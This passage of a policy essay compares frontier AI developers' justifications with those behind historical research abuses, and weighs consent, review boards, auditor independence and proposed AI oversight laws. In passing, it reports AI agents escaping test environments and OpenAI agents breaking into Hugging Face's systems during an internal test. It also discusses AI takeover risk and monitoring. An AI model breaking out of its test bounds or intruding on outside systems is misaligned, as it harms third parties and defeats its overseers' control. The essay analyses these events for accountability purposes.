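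The question is weak because the company answers it about itself, and nobody can see what it would do in a situation that hasn't arisen. But the situation sometimes does arise as a model ages. A model that led the field in 2024 has few secrets left that a competitor would pay for, and its developer may have fixed every flaw the model exploited. If a company withholds its current test records, an outsider who wants to know why can ask for the old ones, with customers' details and dangerous passages removed. If the company still refuses, it should be able to name the rival it is worried about.

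## How much the likeness proves, and where it fails

A company that won't show outsiders its old test records gives them much more reason for suspicion than one that merely says its work is necessary, because people with nothing to hide say that too. The British codebreakers at Bletchley Park worked on an urgent problem, raced an enemy and kept their work secret for about thirty years, and few people think they did wrong.

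People who learn these arguments from the history of research abuse see them only in cases where abuse occurred. Historians study Buchenwald and MKUltra because of what happened there, and governments don't appoint commissions to investigate wartime laboratories that pleaded urgency and treated their volunteers well. The known cases suggest how often abusers pleaded necessity, but to judge how much the likeness proves, we also need to know how often other researchers did.

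### An invented example

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 risky projects are indefensible. Suppose also that 90% of the indefensible projects and 70% of the defensible ones plead necessity, and that 80% of the indefensible projects and 20% of the defensible ones refuse an outside check. These figures are invented.

| What the project does | Indefensible projects | Defensible projects | Share that is indefensible |
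|---|---|---|---|
| Pleads necessity | 180 | 560 | 24% |
| Refuses an outside check | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Accepts an outside check | 40 | 640 | 6% |

If all we know about a project is that it pleads necessity, our estimate of the chance that it is indefensible should rise from 20% to about 24%. If all we know is that it refuses a check, our estimate should rise from 20% to 50%. The plea has little effect because indefensible projects make it only 1.3 times as often as defensible ones, whereas they refuse checks four times as often.

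A developer who uses all five arguments isn't necessarily far more suspect than one who uses only necessity, because the arguments aren't independent. Someone who fears a rival usually also thinks the work is necessary. If the arguments were independent, and each were as weak a sign as the plea of necessity, hearing all five would raise the estimate to about 47%. If every project that made one of the arguments made them all, the estimate would stay at 24%, the same as after hearing necessity alone.

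Refusal is a strong sign in this example only because few defensible projects refuse. If the check were so badly designed that half of the defensible projects refused it, a refusal would raise our estimate only to 29%. If the check were so weak that defensible and indefensible projects accepted it equally often, acceptance would leave our estimate at 20%.

The developers don't fit neatly into the table. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given METR access but limited what it could see or publish. The 20% is also harder to replace with a measured figure than the rest, because nobody has a sample of earlier projects like this one.

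### Likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught officials at Harvard how to use history. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they recommended writing down how a past case resembles the present one and how it differs before relying on it. One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976, when a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic killed a young American soldier. President Ford announced a program to vaccinate the whole country, but the pandemic never came.

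The important similarities between the old experiments and frontier AI lie more in the positions of the people involved than in the arguments they make. In both cases, the people who decide to go ahead stand to gain from it, most of the people who bear the risk have no say, and those making the argument hold most of the facts that could settle it. These are good reasons to look closely at the developers, though the differences between the two cases affect what we should expect to find.

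### Who is harmed, and how

Part of the wrong in the old cases was the choice of subjects. Researchers used prisoners, institutionalized children and hospital patients who could not easily refuse, and the doctors at Willowbrook could name every child they infected. AI developers haven't picked anyone out in this way, which counts in their favor. Nobody can name the people a future AI accident would hurt, and the developers would be among the victims if an AI system escaped everybody's control.

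The Nuremberg judges gave some weight to shared danger. Their Code's fifth principle prohibits experiments that the researcher has reason to expect will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps" those in which the doctors are subjects too. But a drunk driver also shares the danger he creates. That suggests he doesn't expect to crash, but it doesn't give him the right to endanger other people on the road.

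The number of people exposed counts against the developers, since a given chance of disaster is worse when it threatens more people. Anonymous victims are also easier to ignore. The parents at Willowbrook could eventually hire lawyers, but people who haven't yet been harmed can hardly do that.

The developers also differ from Krugman because they risk harm instead of inflicting it. He meant to give children hepatitis, but no AI company wants its models to break into hospital computer systems. The difference is clear for Buchenwald and Willowbrook but less clear for MKUltra, where Sidney Gottlieb thought LSD was fairly harmless and was also taking a risk.

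A risk can still be worse than a deliberate injury if it is large enough. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models do what people intend) at Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A 10% chance of eight billion deaths is 800 million expected deaths.

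That figure is one man's estimate, and Hugging Face's chief executive thinks the chance is close to zero. It also covers everybody's AI together, whereas a single company is responsible for how much it changes the total. Changing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would cause or prevent 8 million expected deaths, and nobody has measured whether Anthropic's work raises or lowers the risk.

### Who pays and who benefits

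Governments ran or paid for most of the old experiments. The Atomic Energy Commission could classify an embarrassing paper as secret, which no AI company can do. An AI company's customers can leave, and its critics can sue. Most importantly, Congress can pass a law that binds the company. Victims of government programs often had no such outside authority to turn to.

This helps only if the authority is willing to act. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead in AI "then nothing else matters", Axios reported. An official who believes that is likely to side with the developers against anyone who wants to slow them.

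Private money also brings a temptation that the CIA officers behind MKUltra didn't face, since they owned no shares in the program. Karpf wrote *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) as Anthropic prepared to sell its shares to the public, and he notes that the company was telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion. He thinks Amodei's fear of AI is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

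OpenAI takes a more favorable view of commerce and says that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. That is a fair defense when a product harms its buyers, because they can switch to another, but a poor one when the harm falls on people who never bought anything from OpenAI, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

The people who bear the risks of AI can also benefit from it, which is a large difference in the developers' favor. The plutonium patients got no medical benefit from the injections, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use AI for work or advice, and the public will share in the cures if AI helps to cure diseases.

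It has limits, though, because a public can benefit on average while some of its members only lose. McKee (2023), who works at Google DeepMind, asks in *Human Participants in AI Research* when it is ethical to recruit people to train models that will replace them. Krugman also said that his experiments benefited the children in them, and it became clear how doubtful that was only when other people analyzed his data.

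### Judging an open case

We know how the old experiments turned out and have at least some of their records, but nobody knows how frontier AI will turn out. This is a reason not to condemn its developers just because their arguments resemble those once used to excuse research abuses.

It is fair to judge the old cases by what a well-informed person could have known at the time. Hindsight makes a 1953 fear of Soviet mind-control drugs look sillier than it was. But people often didn't need hindsight to see that the research was wrong. In 1963, at the height of the Cold War, a CIA inspector objected to the agency's tests on unsuspecting people.

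People may also find out too late whether developing AI was a mistake. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) explains the control dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, society may depend on it too much to change it easily. The CIA could end its LSD tests with an order, but a government that decided in 2035 that AI had been a mistake might find that its hospitals, banks and army couldn't run without it.

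Van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, also warns against letting thrilling scenarios draw attention away from more likely problems. His example is the "grey goo" of nanotechnology, in which tiny robots copy themselves until they have consumed the planet. Some people think AI takeover is such a scenario. They may be right about the extreme versions, but AI agents, unlike nanorobots, have now escaped from several test environments.

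### Developers who warn the public

Unlike the officials behind the plutonium injections and MKUltra, who hid what they were doing, the leaders of the AI companies have spent the autumn of 2026 warning publicly how dangerous their work could be. In September, according to Axios, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

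On November 30 they went further. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block the training or release of a model and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, saw "no path forward without regulation".

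Some AI developers have asked Congress to regulate their work, whereas no CIA official asked for a law that would let Congress stop MKUltra. This is the strongest difference in the developers' favor, but its weight depends on whether a cynical company would have said the same things, and several critics think it would.

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favor. He says large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying and startups can't. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. That would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and half of revenue for a startup that takes in $10 million. Sacks is right about the costs, but lawmakers could avoid the problem by covering only the largest training runs. Some safety advocates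 would object to that exemption, because people can download smaller models and strip out their safeguards.

Tom's Hardware interviewed two other critics for *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, and both think the companies' fears are partly genuine. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, worries that the companies could form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke of King's College London finds the timing of the calls for pacing very suspicious, because cheap Chinese models that anyone can download are undercutting the American companies. In September Mozilla estimated that downloadable models trailed the best closed American ones by just over four months.

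Loke's suspicion is incomplete. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the Chinese models would catch up sooner, which is the opposite of what a worried American company would want. Pacing would help the American companies commercially if it came with measures that also held the Chinese companies back. Amodei does want to keep American controls on chip exports while seeking an agreement with China, and OpenAI reportedly supports tighter controls. So the companies may well expect the whole package to help them, though it could still be good policy.

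Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, says technology companies have long announced one position and paid lobbyists to pursue the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Such conduct is more damaging than a theory about motive. OpenAI was supporting a federal bill on embedded evaluators in the same month, so it may simply prefer one national rule to many state ones. But Congress hasn't passed a national rule, so a company that defeats the state rules in the meantime has no rule to follow.

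A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives something up for it. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. thezvi, who has followed the company closely, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also thinks that circumstances outsiders can't easily see sometimes force its decisions.

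Karpf complained in September that Amodei trusted the industry to regulate itself, and that every one of his proposals benefited Anthropic. The November proposals partly answer him. They would give the government power over Anthropic, and one of them demands more than the company does now. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, while the shortest wait it wants in law is 60 days. A critic could ask why it doesn't already wait 60 days. Anthropic would presumably answer that waiting is a much greater disadvantage when rivals don't have to do it too, which is reasonable, but the company is still asking for a sacrifice it hasn't yet made.

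Even a sincere warning doesn't excuse the person who gives it. Gottlieb could claim he had thought LSD was safe. Hubinger can't claim anything like that about superintelligence, because he has said publicly that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan" to align it and is not clearly on track to have one. He believes the company is trying its best, but someone who thinks his product may kill people and keeps building it needs a better excuse than someone who never suspected a problem. Amodei's warnings therefore don't justify continuing, and his case still depends on his reasons for not stopping.

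The closest historical match for a developer who speaks out may be Henry Beecher, who exposed abuses in his own profession, but Beecher was not running the 22 studies he listed.

### Whether the public are research subjects

The doctors who injected patients with plutonium could have asked each one for consent in a few minutes, but no company can ask eight billion people. AI developers are therefore much less to blame than those doctors for not getting everyone's agreement. But being unable to ask someone does not give you permission. When a patient is unconscious or a small child, doctors look for someone other than the researcher to decide on the patient's behalf.

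Some critics go further and say that releasing AI to the public is itself an experiment on people. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), the data governance scholar Linnet Taylor calls generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation. She traces this to the software industry's habit of "continual beta", releasing unfinished products and watching what people do with them. Students then use ChatGPT to cheat, and lawyers file briefs that cite invented cases. Taylor objects that current rules make individuals responsible for using AI safely, although they are the subjects of the experiment.

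Her best examples are tests of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and a mobile money program in which providers offered their African customers to firms that wanted to try out new products. None of these involves chatbots. A refugee who needs food can hardly refuse an eye scan, which puts her in a position like that of the Stateville prisoners. An office worker who tries a chatbot is much freer, though perhaps less so if his employer requires it.

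Van de Poel accepts that new technology is an experiment on society and asks when such an experiment is permissible. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it to reliably assess its risks and benefits in advance. Frontier AI plainly fits this definition, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design.

He thinks individual consent is the wrong test here. People can accept or decline some risks for themselves, such as the risk from particles in their own sunscreen. Other risks, such as a nuclear meltdown, affect everybody at once. If a collective risk needed everyone's consent, a single objector could veto any project, however much good it would do. Nobody could give informed consent anyway, because some of the risks are unknown.

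So van de Poel looks for the principles behind consent. He sorted the requirements of the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule by moral principle, then adapted them into 16 conditions for experimenting with technology. For example, the public must be informed, and somebody must monitor the experiment and be able to stop it. Developers must scale it up deliberately, so that mistakes are small enough to learn from. "Democratically legitimized bodies" must approve it, in place of individual consent. Because a majority might sacrifice a minority, he adds that people must be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and that its dangers and benefits must be distributed fairly.

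Frontier AI does poorly on several of these conditions. No legislature has approved the attempt to build superintelligence. A person can stop using Claude, but she can't opt out of the risk that AI agents will break into the computers that hold her medical records. Developers come closer to scaling up step by step, since they release models in stages, and the July break-in was a mistake small enough to learn from. But Amodei fears that a similar mistake within a year could be very large, and developers can't learn by trial and error if a mistake kills everyone.

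Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody could consent to superintelligence even if asked, because consent requires understanding and no one can explain or predict what such a system will do. He therefore considers the experiment unethical however the developers run it. Van de Poel's substitute doesn't fully answer this objection, since legislators don't understand superintelligence either.

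Patients do, however, consent to unknown risks. Someone who joins the first human trial of a drug knows that its effects in people are uncertain, and we accept her consent if the doctors have been honest about that. This is acceptable because the trial is small, its doctors usually know what sort of effects are possible, and she can leave. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore strong against creating something that everyone must live with and no one can switch off. It is much weaker against releasing another chatbot, and if it covered every technology whose effects people couldn't foresee, it would have ruled out the printing press.

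Philosophers have also questioned whether "experiment" is the right word. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* points out that a scientist normally controls the system she studies from outside, whereas nobody stands outside a technology that depends on laws and on the people who operate it. OpenAI's staff use the models they study, and what the company can do next depends on its customers, competitors and governments. If so, there is no single experimenter to hold responsible, and van de Poel accordingly requires a clear division of responsibilities. According to Oxford University Press' *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, nobody has formally tested his approach of treating technologies as social experiments, at least in an institution, while medical review committees, for all their faults, have had sixty years of practice.

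### Where research ethics applies literally

AI researchers do sometimes experiment on people in the ordinary sense. Over about four months ending in March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The users didn't know they were talking to AI or taking part in a study. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to arguments that change their minds. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor, or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

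The researchers defended their experiment as necessary. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said the study was crucial because of the topic's "high societal importance." They also said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

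Their goal was important, since governments and companies need to know how well AI can manipulate people. The premise that it required these means is much shakier. OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the same forum's posts, without experimenting on its users. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies that tested an arguably more dangerous kind of persuasion on people who had agreed to take part. The researchers told them beforehand that the information might be inaccurate and didn't hide that participants were talking to an AI. They corrected the false claims before anyone who had heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory could leave. MIT's ethics committee ruled the studies exempt from full review.

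The Zurich team could reply that people behave differently when they know they are in a study. That is true, and it gives their design some scientific value that the MIT studies lack. It may explain why they hid the AI, but not why an account had to pretend to have been raped.

The university's ethics committee had approved the project. After the forum's moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but said the risks were minimal and the insights important. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* quotes the university as saying that the committee's assessments are recommendations with no legal force. The committee plans to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

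AI papers that collect data from people often don't report ethics review or consent. McKee looked at papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 and AAAI from 2021 to 2023. About 9% of the papers had collected new data from people, and of these, only 26% reported an independent ethics review and 18% reported consent. At NeurIPS 44% of such papers reported consent, while at AAAI fewer than 3% did. A language model did the counting. The figures also measure only reporting and probably understate good practice, since researchers may obtain consent without mentioning it. Still, it would be hard to publish a psychology study without saying how consent was obtained.

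The Common Rule, a US regulation, defines research fairly clearly as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An experiment that measures how far a chatbot can change people's political opinions fits the definition. If a company pays for it and no federal agency is involved, the rule usually won't apply, but the ethical reasons for asking participants for their consent are the same.

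Researchers disagree about whether the workers who label data and rate models' answers should be treated as human subjects. The Association for Computational Linguistics, a society for language technology researchers, distinguishes them from human subjects, while other scholars think they deserve similar protection. McKee finds a strong case for including them, because some spend their days reading disturbing material. He adds that companies may ask people who test their latest models to sign confidentiality agreements, which could make them afraid to report harm.

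Releasing a model to the public usually falls outside the definition, because the company wants to sell a product and isn't mainly trying to learn something general about people. Training a model doesn't fit either, since developers are studying the model. Some questions from research ethics can still be useful here, such as who can stop these activities, but a developer that trains a model without every citizen's consent has not broken the Nuremberg Code.

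OpenAI was studying its models when its agents broke into Hugging Face, which was harmed because the test environment failed. The people at Hugging Face were more like neighbors of a chemical plant that has leaked than research subjects. A plant's owners don't ask its neighbors to consent to each batch, but the law requires them to prevent leaks, report those that happen and pay for the damage.

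## Checks that answer each argument

The neighbors of a chemical plant don't have to trust its owner, because an inspector can come in, take samples and order repairs. Each of the five arguments asks the public to take somebody's word on a question of fact, and for each there is a check that would put the question to someone else:

- Necessity: before the work starts, the people who want to do it must show that nothing safer would serve.
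- Rivalry: someone with no stake in the race assesses how close the rival is.
- Inevitability: one rule binds every developer from the same day.
- Expert self-governance: reviewers whom the developer neither chooses nor pays can see the work and stop it.
- Secrecy: nobody may withhold information to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit.

### How the medical checks have worked

Medicine has tried several of these checks for decades, with mixed results. A researcher who wants to run a covered study must satisfy an IRB before enrolling anyone, so the burden of proof falls on the researcher. In the mid-1990s the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which had investigated the plutonium injections, also reviewed the paperwork for 125 recent studies to see how well this arrangement was working. It had few worries about the low-risk research, but the consent forms for some riskier studies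 were uninformative or even misleading, for instance about how likely a treatment was to help. IRBs had approved those forms. The patients the committee interviewed mostly trusted their doctors, so few would have noticed the problem.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the boards by inventing a medical device, a gel for surgeons to pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation to prevent scar tissue. Undercover staff submitted a proposed study of the gel to three commercial IRBs, which charge companies a fee for review. Two rejected the study as unsafe. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it without checking the applicants' false claim that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the gel for sale.

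Three boards are too few to show how often a bad study gets through. But companies choose which board reviews their study, so a dangerous one can get through even if each board is fairly strict. Suppose each board rejects a dangerous study two times in three, the boards' mistakes are unrelated, and a company can try up to three boards in turn. All three would refuse about 30% of the time, or (2/3)³, so the company would get approval about 70% of the time.

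The GAO examined review boards again in January 2023. By then, independent boards, many of them run for profit, reviewed about half of the studies of experimental drugs, up from a quarter in 2012. The federal office that protects research subjects aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, it would need more than 500 years to visit the country's roughly 2,300 boards. The Food and Drug Administration made about 130 inspections a year. The GAO also found that the agencies had no good way to measure whether the boards protect people.

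Nobody can say, then, how much harm IRBs have prevented, but IRBs have changed who researchers must persuade. Two boards rejected the fake gel, whereas in 1953 Sidney Gottlieb didn't have to convince any committee before his colleague put LSD in the Cointreau.

The best evidence on who should choose the reviewer comes from outside medicine. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, but a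 reviewer chosen and paid by an AI developer would have much the same incentive to report favorably.

In March 1997, President Clinton issued a memorandum that set separate rules for classified research on people. Researchers may not waive consent, and they must normally tell subjects that the study is classified and which agency is sponsoring it. The review board must include someone from outside the government who has a security clearance, and a member who objects can appeal as far as the White House science office. The government is supposed to publish the number of such studies each year.

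Outsiders can hardly judge how well these rules have worked, because the studies are secret, but the design is sensible. A cleared outsider can examine a secret without making it public, and the yearly count at least lets people know that there is something to ask about. President Obama's 2009 order on classification also prohibited officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1947 instruction, which told staff to keep papers secret for fear of public opinion and lawsuits, would have openly broken that rule.

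### What review boards don't look at

An IRB protects the people in a study and mostly does not consider anyone else. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, quote the federal rule that a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A professor who asks twenty students to rate a chatbot's answers may need approval. But if she trains a model that a police state could use to track dissidents, many boards will decline to review the work because she is studying an algorithm.

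There is a decent reason for the rule that stops IRBs from considering how a study's results might eventually be used. A committee that could block a study because of what someone might do with the results in twenty years could block almost anything. But AI's worst risks are of this long-term kind, so extending IRBs to AI companies without changing the rule would accomplish little.

Bernstein and colleagues built a board at Stanford, the Ethics and Society Review, to fill the gap. Researchers who apply to a large AI funding program there must describe the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explain how they plan to address them. The board added the requirement for a plan because early applicants tended to argue that the risks were unlikely. At least two professors from different fields read each proposal, and applicants receive the money only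 after the review is finished.

In one case, researchers wanted to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system that learned to keep students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team committed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher and to consult experts on educational equity.

In its first year the board reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large ones and ten of the 35 small ones for more work, and eventually supported every project. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt that the process had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again.

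These figures are encouraging but uncertain. Only 23 of the 35 lead researchers on the small grants replied, and if the other twelve changed nothing, the share falls to about 38%. The researchers judged their own behavior, nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied because they liked the idea of the review. The board could only make recommendations, because the funding program kept the final decision.

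The most useful feature of Stanford's ethics review for AI companies is that it is a condition of funding. Most AI research at Stanford would not otherwise need ethics approval, but nearly all of it needs money. OpenAI and Anthropic don't apply for grants, so a law, customer or investor would have to require them to undergo review.

### Who reviews the developers now

These are the main checks on frontier developers as of early December 2026, including two that exist only on paper.

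| Check | Who picks the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer assesses itself | Published safety plans, incident reports | Nobody directly; the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement since August 2026 | The European Commission | Documents and, on demand, the model | The Commission can order a model off the European market |
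| US testing before release, under a June 2026 executive order | The developer decides whether to take part | What the developer submits | Nobody, under the order itself |
| METR's staff inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| Leaked Anthropic draft bill | The developer, from a federal register | The developer and its models, periodically | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
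| Amodei's five principles | The government hires or licenses reviewers | About what an employee sees | An agency could block training, internal use or release |

California's SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report serious incidents within 15 days, share some internal assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, written just before the bill became law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have made developers liable for critical harms and required a way to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it, as Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) recounts. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have barred some dangerous releases, but the version the governor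 signed is much closer to SB 53.

These laws answer the argument from secrecy better than the others, because they require companies to report incidents without waiting for a newspaper to ask. They are weak on self-governance, because each developer writes the plan that the state enforces. The blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, and he infers that a company will file one plan and follow another. A more innocent explanation is that companies promise less when they can be fined for breaking the promise. Either way, the enforceable document is probably the weaker one.

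Lawmakers have begun to address who reviews AI developers. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which Wiblin considers a flagship law alongside California's and New York's.

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. This comes closest to a reviewer whom the developer neither chooses nor pays. But the AI Act mostly concerns models that companies put on the European market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in the United States, and it isn't clear that the Commission could have halted that test. The Commission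 has also had these powers for only four months.

Federal AI testing in the United States is voluntary, and some proposals to make it compulsory would add little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework that would require the government's AI testing center to evaluate every frontier model before release. The center couldn't block a model, and developers could release one anyway if the center missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the center's staffing. The institute adds that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, since there are only about five frontier labs to cover.

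### METR inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei pledged that evaluators would get desks and badges and could publish their key findings about risks, incidents and the access they received without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Ough (2026) in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*. But in negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

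Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15, six METR employees have about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material, or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

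METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup, which came from an earlier project of about eleven weeks, shows what such access can achieve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing information that could accelerate other developers.

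Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what was driving the speedup would give other companies "a roadmap" and so increase the risks that worried METR. His reasons are competitive as well as safety-related, and both are believable. Readers have to trust METR about the hidden evidence, but that's better than having to trust Anthropic.

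Without METR, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's own account of its risks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR also judged that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

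But METR could only publish its findings. It couldn't make Anthropic correct the report, let alone stop a training run. METR is funded by donations and takes no pay from developers, though it does accept access and free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they review or depend on it financially or operationally. METR needs Anthropic's permission for access, so it depends on the company somewhat, and only a law requiring that access would change this.

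### The leaked bill and the five principles

The draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices leaked in October. Under the bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each large developer periodically, and report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours of finding them. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Only Commerce could seek to halt a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

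Wiblin lists further hurdles. The department would have to explain how and when the model could cause the catastrophe and show that nothing less restrictive would prevent it. The judge would give no weight to the department's expertise, and an order would expire after 45 days unless the department proved its case again. Wiblin notes that a 10% chance of human extinction next year might not count as "present or impending" harm, although a likely attack next week that would kill 60 people would qualify.

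The Nuremberg Code in effect required researchers to show that no other method would work. This draft would shift the burden of proof to regulators, who would have to show that another method would work before they could stop the research.

The draft bill was also weak on the choice of reviewer. Evaluators had to register, but nobody would license them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that auditors would compete to sell developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, in a comment that appears in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The cases of the Gujarat auditors and Coast IRB suggest that he is right. He still called the draft "pretty reasonable", and better than the FRONTIER Act, the rival House bill, at giving auditors continuing work and access to information.

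Critics objected most strongly to the bill's override of state laws. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Wiblin thinks Anthropic's draft was meant to take that sort of power away from states, although a drafting error left it in place.

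Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered in a statement that thezvi reprints. He said the draft put the company's June policy proposals into legal language for a few offices that had asked to see it, and left out things Anthropic wants. He said the casualty and damage thresholds came from California law. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is open to abuse, but not one so strict that nobody ever uses the power. He promised to narrow the override of state law and said Anthropic was considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". He added that a judge could halt a model's use inside a company, and that developers would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems.

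The last point is a fair reply to thezvi's complaint that the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered anything. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in, but Commerce probably couldn't have stopped anything, because the damage was small and no one could have shown that the next disaster was imminent.

Six weeks later Amodei proposed something much stronger. Under his first principle, companies would assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Under the second, government agencies or organizations they license would test models, and the government could block unacceptable ones. The third would embed evaluators in every frontier company, following the pattern of bank supervision. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes his wording that they "could come directly from the government, or could be private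 organizations licensed by governments". The fourth is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Under the fifth, an agency would set capability thresholds, and a developer would have to meet the matching safety requirements before training or deploying a model beyond a threshold.

The fifth principle puts the burden of proof back on the developer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, so nobody can tell yet whether the first would stop anything. He also now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can add to, and says that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

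He still hasn't said who would choose among the licensed evaluators. If each developer picked its own, the shopping problem would return in a milder form. A government could solve it as the researchers in Gujarat did, by assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund that the developers pay into.

### Assessing the rival

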